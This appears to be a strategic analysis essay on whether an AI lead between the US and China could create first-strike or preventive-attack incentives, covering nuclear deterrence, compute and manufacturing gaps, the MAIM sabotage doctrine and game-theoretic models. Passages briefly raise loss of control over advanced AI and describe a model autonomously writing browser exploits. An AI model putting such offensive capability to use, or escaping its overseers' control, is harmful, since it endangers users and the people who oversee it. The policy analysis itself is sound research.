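His argument is strongest when the attacker is a government that wants to be confident before it attacks. It is less reassuring for a small nuclear power that fails to notice the danger or can't afford to respond. The earlier calculation with 100 weapons also assumed that each weapon's survival was independent of the others. A single flaw in shared software could disable many weapons, although a single fault in the attacker's sensors could spare many.

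### The case for AI dominance

Other writers believe that a large lead in AI would defeat any deterrent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". One proponent, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is close to Gubrud's argument about interceptors, with robots in place of assemblers. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on both how fast the leader can build factories and how intelligent its AI is, and it doesn't explain how interceptors would stop a bomb delivered by boat.

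In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether people can judge if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare people debating this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon sees little value in trying to define an intelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

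The comparison with gorillas is a fair warning against treating today's list of countermeasures as complete. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But the comparison gives no reason to expect any particular attack to succeed. A government with such an AI would still have to rely on the AI's prediction that the plan would work, and could lose its cities if the prediction were wrong.

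### China's growing arsenal

China is a smaller nuclear power that is enlarging its arsenal. It had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), which means the arsenal doubles about every six and a half years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also put the total at 620 in June (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add at least twice as many warheads a year as it has averaged since 2019.

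Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China's buildup is mainly a response to American counterforce and missile defences. China designed its earlier force with the Soviet Union in mind, and stopped building in the 1980s once it could hit back at Soviet cities. Few of those weapons could reach the United States, which China's leaders came to see as their main adversary after 2011. China's government says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. Some American officials and analysts believe it wants parity with the United States or the ability to coerce its neighbours. If Zhang is right, the size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

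The buildup resembles what Gubrud expected of a trailing nuclear power, although China began it for reasons that had little to do with AI. Only part of it involves hiding weapons. China has added mobile and submarine-launched missiles, but since 2020 it has also built about 320 silos in three desert fields, easily visible to satellites. An attacker would need more warheads to destroy these silos, about 640 if it assigned two to each. The silos also give China a reason to fire before an attack arrives, and the US Defense Department says that China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability.

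### When leaders fear a first strike that would not work

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's weapons, and they may wrongly believe that a disarming strike would succeed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a state might launch a preventive attack because it feared that its rival was close to being able to disarm it. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire.

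The fourth row of the table shows how this could happen. The weaker state has 200 warheads, 50 of them hidden, and 65 would survive an attack, so its leaders can wait for proof that one is under way. If they wrongly believe that the rival's AI has found the hidden warheads, they expect only 20 to survive and may decide to launch on warning, even though neither side's forces have changed.

Waiting for proof has mattered in the past. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, received a report in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were incoming. By pimpale's account, he learned that it was false about a minute before he planned to call the president. In 1983 sunlight reflected from a cloud caused a Soviet warning satellite to report a missile launch. An American official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating,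 but a government that expects to lose its weapons in the first ten minutes may be unwilling to wait that long.

Such a government might hand part of the decision to machines. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions could appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. They mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, though according to pimpale, if the leadership could not be reached, it only passed launch authority to people in a bunker. Soviet planners briefly considered a fully automatic version but rejected it because they thought the risk of accidental nuclear war was too great.

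## How quickly, and how visibly, could a lead in AI become a military lead?

A country would need manufacturing capacity to build thousands of interceptors or robot factories. The United States leads China in AI models and computing power but trails it in most kinds of production.

### The gap between the best models

In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the best American systems (CAISI, 2026). Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of a recent flagship model from the American company Anthropic in one public ranking and cost 40 per cent less to use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited this as a sign that the gap might have collapsed.

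Estimates from the autumn are close to the old figure again. *America and China*, a November essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) performs about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

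China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of only about 3 per cent. This is consistent with a gap of eight months, since scores bunch together near the top of a test. Months are more useful here because a window is a length of time. But all these comparisons cover only released models, so the real gap is longer if American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do.

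The gap also depends on what the trailing side can take from the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate China's home-grown capability from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation* (training one model on another's answers). If they are right that distillation matters a lot, halting improvement in American models or making them harder to copy would slow some of China's progress.

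### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. The lead may still be growing, as the American share of new capacity reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but they are weaker, partly because of American export controls.

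Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. The United States has seven times China's capacity, which is 2.8 doublings, so at that pace China would need about 20 months to reach today's US capacity. Chinese models are only six to nine months behind, so China is getting more out of each chip, or more from American models, than its share of the hardware would suggest.

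### Factories, ships, robots and energy

China accounts for well over a quarter of the world's manufacturing by value, and the United States for about a sixth. Chinese yards build about half of the world's commercial shipping tonnage, and American yards about 0.1 per cent. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but, unlike the United States, has to import most of its oil.

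Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and that one Chinese company, Unitree, had about 40 per cent of the market. They think China could build a new robot factory in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, while most Western countries would need more than two years, or six to ten months if they converted an existing car plant.

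Gubrud's four inequalities therefore do not all favor the same country. The United States has the smarter computers, but China can expand production faster. The two countries are almost the same size, though China has more electrical power to run factories. Weapon quality is the hardest to judge. The RAND simulation of an air war over Taiwan gave the American side an edge of 4.7 to 1 per aircraft, but that simulation is well over a decade old.

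The United States leads in AI and China leads in manufacturing, so each could believe it has a limited time to act before it loses its advantage. American leaders might fear that China will catch up in AI while keeping its lead in factories. Chinese leaders might fear that the United States will use AI to build an automated industry that makes China's lead in factories irrelevant.

### The case for rapid growth

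The argument that an AI lead will quickly become a military lead has two steps. AI first speeds up AI research, and then robots build more robots.

The first step depends on how much AI improves with extra research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* discusses whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of algorithms when the number of chips stays the same. If it does, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again.

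In a simple model, the rate of research is proportional to the efficiency of the algorithms. If each doubling of the total research done so far makes the algorithms 2.3 times as efficient, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. If they become only 1.7 times as efficient, each doubling of efficiency takes 24 per cent longer than the one before. Progress speeds up if the factor is above 2 and slows down if it is below 2. Past research gives estimates on both sides, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the true value is above 2. Progress also stops sooner if researchers run short of chips for experiments.

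In the earlier example where each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, a 2 to 1 lead grew to 52 to 1. A lead of six to nine months in AI could widen in the same way. Parrack adds that as AI improves, computing power increasingly provides speed and manpower, because more chips mean more AI researchers and more AI workers for the economy and the armed forces. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running on cheap models. If these were split according to present shares of computing power, the United States would have about 1.4 billion and China 200 million.

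Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies compete. If the largest American company had a quarter of the American total, it would hold 18 per cent of the world's capacity, less than twice China's 10 per cent.

The second step is what Forethought calls an *industrial explosion*. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases. First, AI tells human workers what to build and how. Robots then take over the physical work, so that industry becomes an "autonomous replicator". In the last phase, industry moves to atomically precise manufacturing, which is the case Gubrud originally considered. The paper also discusses reasons to think that the physical economy could eventually double every week, and how far natural resources would limit that growth.

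AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a much slower rate, with physical output doubling about once a year in an economy without human workers. It assumes that AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machines it would need are fairly easy to build, and that this labour would be cheap. The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

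Making weapons slows growth in any such economy. Suppose an automated industry worth $100 billion can double in a year by putting all its output into new factories, robots and power plants. If a government takes half the output as weapons, the industry grows by 50 per cent a year and needs about 20 months to double. A state that planned to strike in three years would want to start by building mostly factories, which look peaceful, and switch to weapons late.

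Tesla's factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest built in recent years, took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Unless each factory could equip many others at once, an economy that doubled every week, rather than every year, would have to build factories, mines, smelters and power lines about 35 times as fast. Davidson and MacAskill place such speeds late in the process, so those speeds are weak evidence about the first few years.

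Forethought's researchers also ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. China would enter the industrial race with more factories and shorter construction times, and it might start almost as early as the leader if its models were only months behind.

### What production has done so far

Denain and Rivière measured how fast the world's robot production was growing between 2022 and 2025.

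| Product | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

The high figure for humanoids starts from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. World drone production took almost three years to double despite the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's own output roughly doubled in a year, but Ukraine was one country concentrating on one kind of weapon.

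Wartime governments have sometimes increased production even faster. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Tank production grew almost 4.5-fold a year, doubling in less than six months. Human workers achieved both rates, which are faster than AI Frontiers' estimate for a fully automated economy.

A country can increase its arms production much faster than its economy grows, as long as it has civilian industry left to convert. Car factories, for example, have switched to making weapons. In a short race, the size of the existing industrial base could therefore matter more than who has the best AI, which would favour China.

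The supply of parts also limits production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that today's supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 30 times present output. They expect that limit to rise. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Drone production has fewer bottlenecks and could reach 100 to 200 million a year. These estimates leave out robots that build robots, so they are probably too low if that step works at all.

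### Why a lead might not become power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI would not automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To do that, AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this might fail. New military capabilities are only one of five ways the report lists in which AGI could change the balance. The others are economic growth, influence over information, political upheaval and a loss of control over the AI itself, and the last two could weaken the country that developed AGI first.

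Rendall and colleagues mention a related doubt, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, three for design and seven for testing, contracts, production lines and training. AI that did the design work a hundred times as fast would cut the total to about seven years. Obtaining materials and building new plants can also take years. In the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with heavy government funding and an obvious emergency.

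AI could shorten some of the other seven years too. Better simulation might replace some tests, and governments at war skip much of their usual procurement process. In Ukraine, drone makers began in workshops rather than factories. The CNAS argument that conversion takes work is surely right, but it includes no estimate of how long conversion takes, and the first-strike incentive depends on that length of time.

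The delay in turning better AI into weapons matters most relative to the length of the AI lead. If the United States is nine months ahead in AI and needs two years to build the factories that its AI has designed, China will have similar AI long before those factories open. A lead that ends before it produces any weapons creates little reason to strike or to fear a strike. Those reasons become stronger if the feedback loop in AI research lengthens the lead, or if computing power matters more than the quality of the best model, since the United States could still run seven times as many AI workers with equal models.

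Cyberattacks hardly need factories. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, wrote working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, the model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack unrepaired browsers. An AI lead can therefore become an offensive capability within days. But anyone could download this model, so a lead of this kind may not last long. An attacker could open a campaign with cyberattacks, but would still need other forces to take territory or destroy an arsenal.

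### What a rival could see

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, and Epoch used customs records to trace where they went, but this method misses some. Stewart reports that trade data pointed to about $3 billion of chips smuggled to China through Malaysia. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for a serious project, and outsiders noticed the smuggling only after it had left a trail. Customs records would also help little in tracking chips that China made and packaged itself.

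Power, heat and construction are harder to disguise. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and almost all of it leaves the building as heat. Satellites can photograph the site during construction and later detect the warm cooling equipment. New power lines and substations also reveal the site.

A secret programme can also be revealed when its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A government that moved its best AI researchers into a secret programme might raise the same suspicion if they all stopped publishing at once. But companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a halt in publishing would reveal less now.

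A rival cannot learn from any of this what the computers are doing. The same machines can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and design weapons in the afternoon. An algorithm that doubles the useful work each chip does requires no new chips, power or construction, and an unreleased model is a file on existing machines. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor observable. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. One of them might even enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

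Errors in judging a rival's algorithms could be large. If the trailing side's algorithms were seven times as efficient as those of the United States, it would match the United States with a seventh of the computing power, but an analyst who counted chips would still think it was far behind.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the two leading American AI companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, according to Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). The companies told the US government promptly and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods, name the systems affected or give exact dates for the discoveries.

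Three days earlier, American security agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The mathematician Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA quite rare (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

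A foreign intelligence service that knew both companies' chip counts, power supplies and staff lists could still have learned nothing about these discoveries, because nothing in the physical world changed when the models found the flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given a hint in July. It described how the Claude Mythos Preview model had helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. A careful reader would have inferred that AI could now do this sort of work, but would not have known which systems were vulnerable.

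The military value of the December findings depends on details the companies have withheld. In general, a state that can break an enemy's encryption might read its orders, and a state that can forge digital signatures might send false ones. Such an advantage is an unusually clear example of a window of opportunity. It lasts until the victim changes its encryption, and its owner can't use it as a threat, because a rival that heard the threat would start replacing its systems. A government with hostile plans would have a strong reason to keep the weakness secret and use it once, at the start of a war.

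The American government and the companies instead issued a public warning, so rivals also know to protect themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The government and the companies may have had little choice but to give the warning, because two companies made these discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. The United States can't count what a Chinese laboratory may have found either.

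### Detection delay and doubling time

The table applies the doubling formula to the rates above to show how far a state would get ahead of a rival that started equal and made no progress until it responded.

| Doubling time | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 months (world drone production) | 1.02 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 12 months (AI Frontiers' automated economy) | 1.06 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
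| 7 months (AI computing capacity) | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1 week (Davidson and MacAskill's late phase) | 20 to 1 | limited only by resources | limited only by resources |

At present rates of growth, if a rival watches construction sites and responds within six months, the leader's advantage stays well below the "few to one" ratio that Gubrud thought an attacker might need. If the leader's economy doubled every week, its advantage would exceed that ratio in less than a month, and satellite photographs would be out of date by the time an analyst had written them up.

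To respond to a buildup, a rival has to notice it and then build factories of its own. Suppose each side takes six months to notice the other's buildup, and production doubles every year. If China then needs eight months to build new factories, it falls 14 months behind and is outnumbered 2.2 to 1. If the United States needs two years, it falls 30 months behind and is outnumbered almost 6 to 1. The United States could match China's eight months by converting car plants, if it had planned the conversion in advance. Building faster in this way would save it 16 months, while perfect intelligence would save only six.

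Nobody outside a laboratory can observe how quickly its AI software is improving. A laboratory could improve its algorithms several times over without any change in its electricity use. It would take factories, which are visible, to turn that improvement into tanks or interceptors, but not to use it for cyberattacks or codebreaking. A government that has seen no sign of these capabilities therefore can't tell whether a rival lacks them or is hiding them.

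## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A government that expects a rival's AI to overturn the balance of power could try to destroy the data centres that train it. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked when a government would do so. They analysed three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. But they thought a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack preventively than one trying to stop a rival from getting a monopoly. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

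Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter, quotes the four variables they use:

- the kind of power shift that a state expects
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- how much each of them would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, which includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

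Their finding supports Gubrud's scenario of an old superpower attacking a challenger that is catching up, more than his scenario of the trailing side attacking. The match isn't exact, because Gubrud's trailing side attacks with weapons it has built in secret, whereas a state that attacks to prevent a monopoly has no lead to use. If a weaker country reached AGI first, it would hold the monopoly and have the stronger motive to attack.

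In Fearon's model, the difference could arise even if both states stood to lose equally much. Suppose sole possession of AGI raises a state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 per cent. A monopolist whose rival is about to get AGI expects its chance to fall from 80 to 50 per cent, while a state whose rival is about to become a monopolist expects a fall from 50 to 20 per cent. With the same patience as before, and with the rival again making the offers, both attack if war costs each 0.2 a year. At a cost of 0.45, only the monopolist attacks, because war is still worth 0.35 a year to it but only 0.05 to the other state. At 0.75, neither attacks.

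A monopolist would also have seen AGI work, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. Burdette and Demelash put no number on "low", and there have been no wars over AGI to check their estimate against. So their ranking of the two motives is more useful than their estimate of the overall risk.

Talking about AGI could itself be dangerous because so much depends on what leaders believe. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says that government advisers who convince leaders that AGI will change the world may make an attack more likely, but that keeping leaders uninformed seems crazy.

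Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an army using AGI would still face most of the problems that make decisive victory over a great power so difficult, even though AGI could make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones. The essay concludes that preemptive and preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers agree. A government that expects AGI to revolutionise warfare could still attack, even if that expectation is wrong.

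### Sabotage as a deterrent

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think great powers will not let a rival reach superintelligence alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They name it after mutual assured destruction and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

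In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into separate claims, which helps because each could be false even if the others are true. The first is that if one state alone had an AI system better than people in every strategically important field, its rivals would fear for their security and even their survival. That state might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. A rival therefore has a reason to interfere whether or not it expects the state to keep control.

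The next claim is that interference is fairly easy. A large AI project needs computers, electricity and cooling in known places, and rivals can attack any of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe options ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile or bomb strikes on data centres. If rivals can do this, a bid for dominance is likely to fail, and a state that knows this has little reason to make one.

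How well the threat of sabotage deters a bid depends on how often sabotage succeeds and how much damage it does. Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 to the state that makes it. If sabotage only ruins a training run and the bidder loses 0.5, rivals must stop more than 95 per cent of bids to make bidding unattractive. That threshold falls to 83 per cent if they destroy data centres worth 2, and to 50 per cent if the bidder loses 10 in the attack. Covert cyberattacks, the least provocative form of sabotage, are therefore the weakest deterrent because they do the least damage.

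The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A state with a second-strike capability can wait until its enemy attacks, but under MAIM a state must act on a forecast and sabotage its rival's AI programme before the programme succeeds. The sabotage is therefore a preventive attack.

The trailing side may also lose its ability to sabotage the leader. As the leader's AI improves, it could find and repair weaknesses in the leader's own networks, and the leader could use its growing wealth to protect its data centres. A trailing side that expects this has a reason to sabotage early, while it still can. MAIM could then create the kind of first-strike incentive it is meant to remove.

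### Where the deterrent could fail

The line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance is unclear. Companies train better models all the time, and no single model is obviously the one a rival must stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes distinguishing acceptable uses of AI from destabilising projects, above all those in which AI takes over AI research. But AI is likely to take over that research gradually, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that the AI agents now writing much of the code for AI engineering may already be an early stage of this. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a laboratory had begun a destabilising project.

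Another problem is that satellite photographs do not show what a data centre is computing. A source inside a laboratory could reveal far more. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that people are a persistent weakness in any secret project, because they make mistakes, act on their beliefs, take bribes and give in to threats. But a government would have to trust its source before risking a war.

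Analysts also disagree about whether sabotage would stop an AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) disagree with MAIM's proponents in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, as Rendall and colleagues note. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their April 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

The doubling formula gives a rough estimate of how far a strike could set a rival back. If the victim could rebuild as fast as the world's AI computing capacity is growing, doubling every seven months, losing half its capacity would set it back seven months, which is about the present gap between American and Chinese models. Losing nine-tenths would set it back about 23 months. The delay would be longer if the victim could not get new chips, so a strike would hurt China more under American export controls, and the United States more if it also lost access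 to factories in Taiwan.

A strike can delay a model's training. Once trained, the model is a file that its owner can copy to many places. Bombing the largest data centres would then reduce the number of copies that can run at once but leave the model intact.

A state can make a strike less effective by spreading its computing over many sites. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if progress towards AGI depends on very large facilities. But spreading out also makes secrets harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman expect strict security against theft to require extreme centralisation, which would leave the project more vulnerable to a single military attack.

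The most serious danger is escalation. If China discovered that someone had interfered with its most important training run, it couldn't easily tell whether the intruder wanted only to slow the project or was also preparing to disable its military networks. China might retaliate against American data centres, and each side could justify its next attack as a response to the last one.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. He considers MAIM a compelling contribution to the debate but would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

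Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond to these problems by proposing that states build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and make the possible steps of escalation clear in advance. Their claim that MAIM already exists is also a partial reply, because if it does, rejecting the idea would not remove the motive for sabotage. That claim is hard to check, since governments rarely announce covert attacks. Even if each state wants to sabotage the other, the threat may not deter anyone and could just as well lead to repeated attacks.

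A treaty could make the threshold for an attack clearer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that allows "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes, but only after all diplomacy had failed, and the attackers would have to stop once they had removed the threat. Similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. The draft makes them explicit because states are easier to deter when they know what will provoke an attack, and because defining acceptable attacks makes them harder to misuse.

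The motive here differs from the one Gubrud describes. The purpose of an airstrike under the treaty would be to stop a technology that might destroy everyone, whoever owned it, so a state could support the strike even if the project posed no threat to its rank among the powers. The target might doubt that motive, because a dominant power that bombed its only serious competitor for this reason would also keep its lead.

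### Stokes's report and the strikes in the Gulf

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* through CNAS. News reports presented it as a call to consider bombing China. Wilkins wrote in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) that Stokes wanted the United States to start preparing drills, up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres.

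The summary of Stokes's report lists nine recommendations, none of which is a strike. The closest is a scenario exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, watching for important performance thresholds and discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

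In the body of the report, Stokes considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough put China ahead. He discusses diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including preventive strikes before China had AGI. He notes that a lagging state could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Wilkins quotes him as saying that "cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Officials would first have to decide which sites to hit and with which weapons, and judge whether the attack might start a general war.

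The headlines are therefore exaggerated, but Stokes did want the government to plan seriously. At an event after publication, he said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

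Kennedy's advisers studied a strike on China's nuclear programme in 1963, but the United States did not attack. Planning may restrain a government if it shows how little a strike would achieve. But public talk of a strike can alarm the target, as Fisher's remarks about Kiel did in Germany. Chinese officials can read American reports and may not distinguish much between studying an option and recommending it.

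Theft has clear advantages over bombing for a state that has fallen behind. It kills nobody, and if it succeeds it gives the thief the technology instead of only delaying the owner. Stokes argued that China's alleged thefts of American technology would justify the United States in doing the same, although he acknowledged that American intelligence has not been organised for such espionage in decades. A leading state that expects theft may think its monopoly will be short, and Burdette and Demelash's analysis suggests that this could tempt it to attack.

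Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iran reportedly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that a country far behind in AI can hit expensive computing facilities with ordinary weapons.

Iran's attacks on data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain are weak evidence that a state would start a war over AI. Iran was already at war, and nobody has suggested that it was trying to stop either country from reaching AGI. Many past attacks on nuclear facilities also happened during wars that began for other reasons. A state already at war might attack a data centre even if it would never have started a war over one.

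### What games and exercises add

A simple game shows why two states might both choose sabotage even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Suppose winning the race to AGI is worth 10 and each state has an even chance of winning, so mutual restraint is worth 5 to each. A state that sabotages its rival loses 1 by doing so. If only one state does it, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. If both do it, the chances are even again.

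| | Rival shows restraint | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint | 5 | 2 |
| State sabotages | 7 | 4 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the state choosing the row, and the rival faces the same choice. Whatever the rival does, the state gains 2 by choosing sabotage. So if they play only once, both choose sabotage and get 4 each instead of 5.

Repeated rounds could encourage restraint, because a state that sabotages its rival can expect retaliation later. With these numbers, restraint can last if each side thinks there is at least a two in three chance of another round and values later rounds as much as the present one. A race to AGI may not meet these conditions. If one side expects the race to end soon, or thinks its rival could never retaliate after losing, the threat of retaliation weakens just when sabotage is most valuable.

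Root (2026) works through a series of such games for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, giving the mathematics and likely actions for each. The last game adds cumulative risks that the players share, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others, or systems that pursue the wrong goals. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

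The table shows how this might happen. Suppose each act of sabotage makes laboratories hurry and neglect safety, and the expected harm lowers each state's payoff by 2.5. Sabotage alone is then worth 4.5 instead of 7, less than the 5 from mutual restraint. If the rival sabotages anyway, doing nothing is worth -0.5 and joining in is worth -1, so restraint is now the better choice in both cases. This result holds only if the shared harm from each act is greater than 2 and both governments believe it is. A government that dismisses the danger will still base its decision on the original payoffs.

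RAND exercises with human players have produced more direct evidence about beliefs. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Participants who thought the first state to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

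This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's account of when leaders might attack. But the participants who wanted a tougher response may have differed from the rest in other ways, and recommending an aggressive policy in an exercise puts nobody in danger. *Infinite Potential* is better evidence that beliefs about AGI influence advice than that they would lead a president to order an attack.

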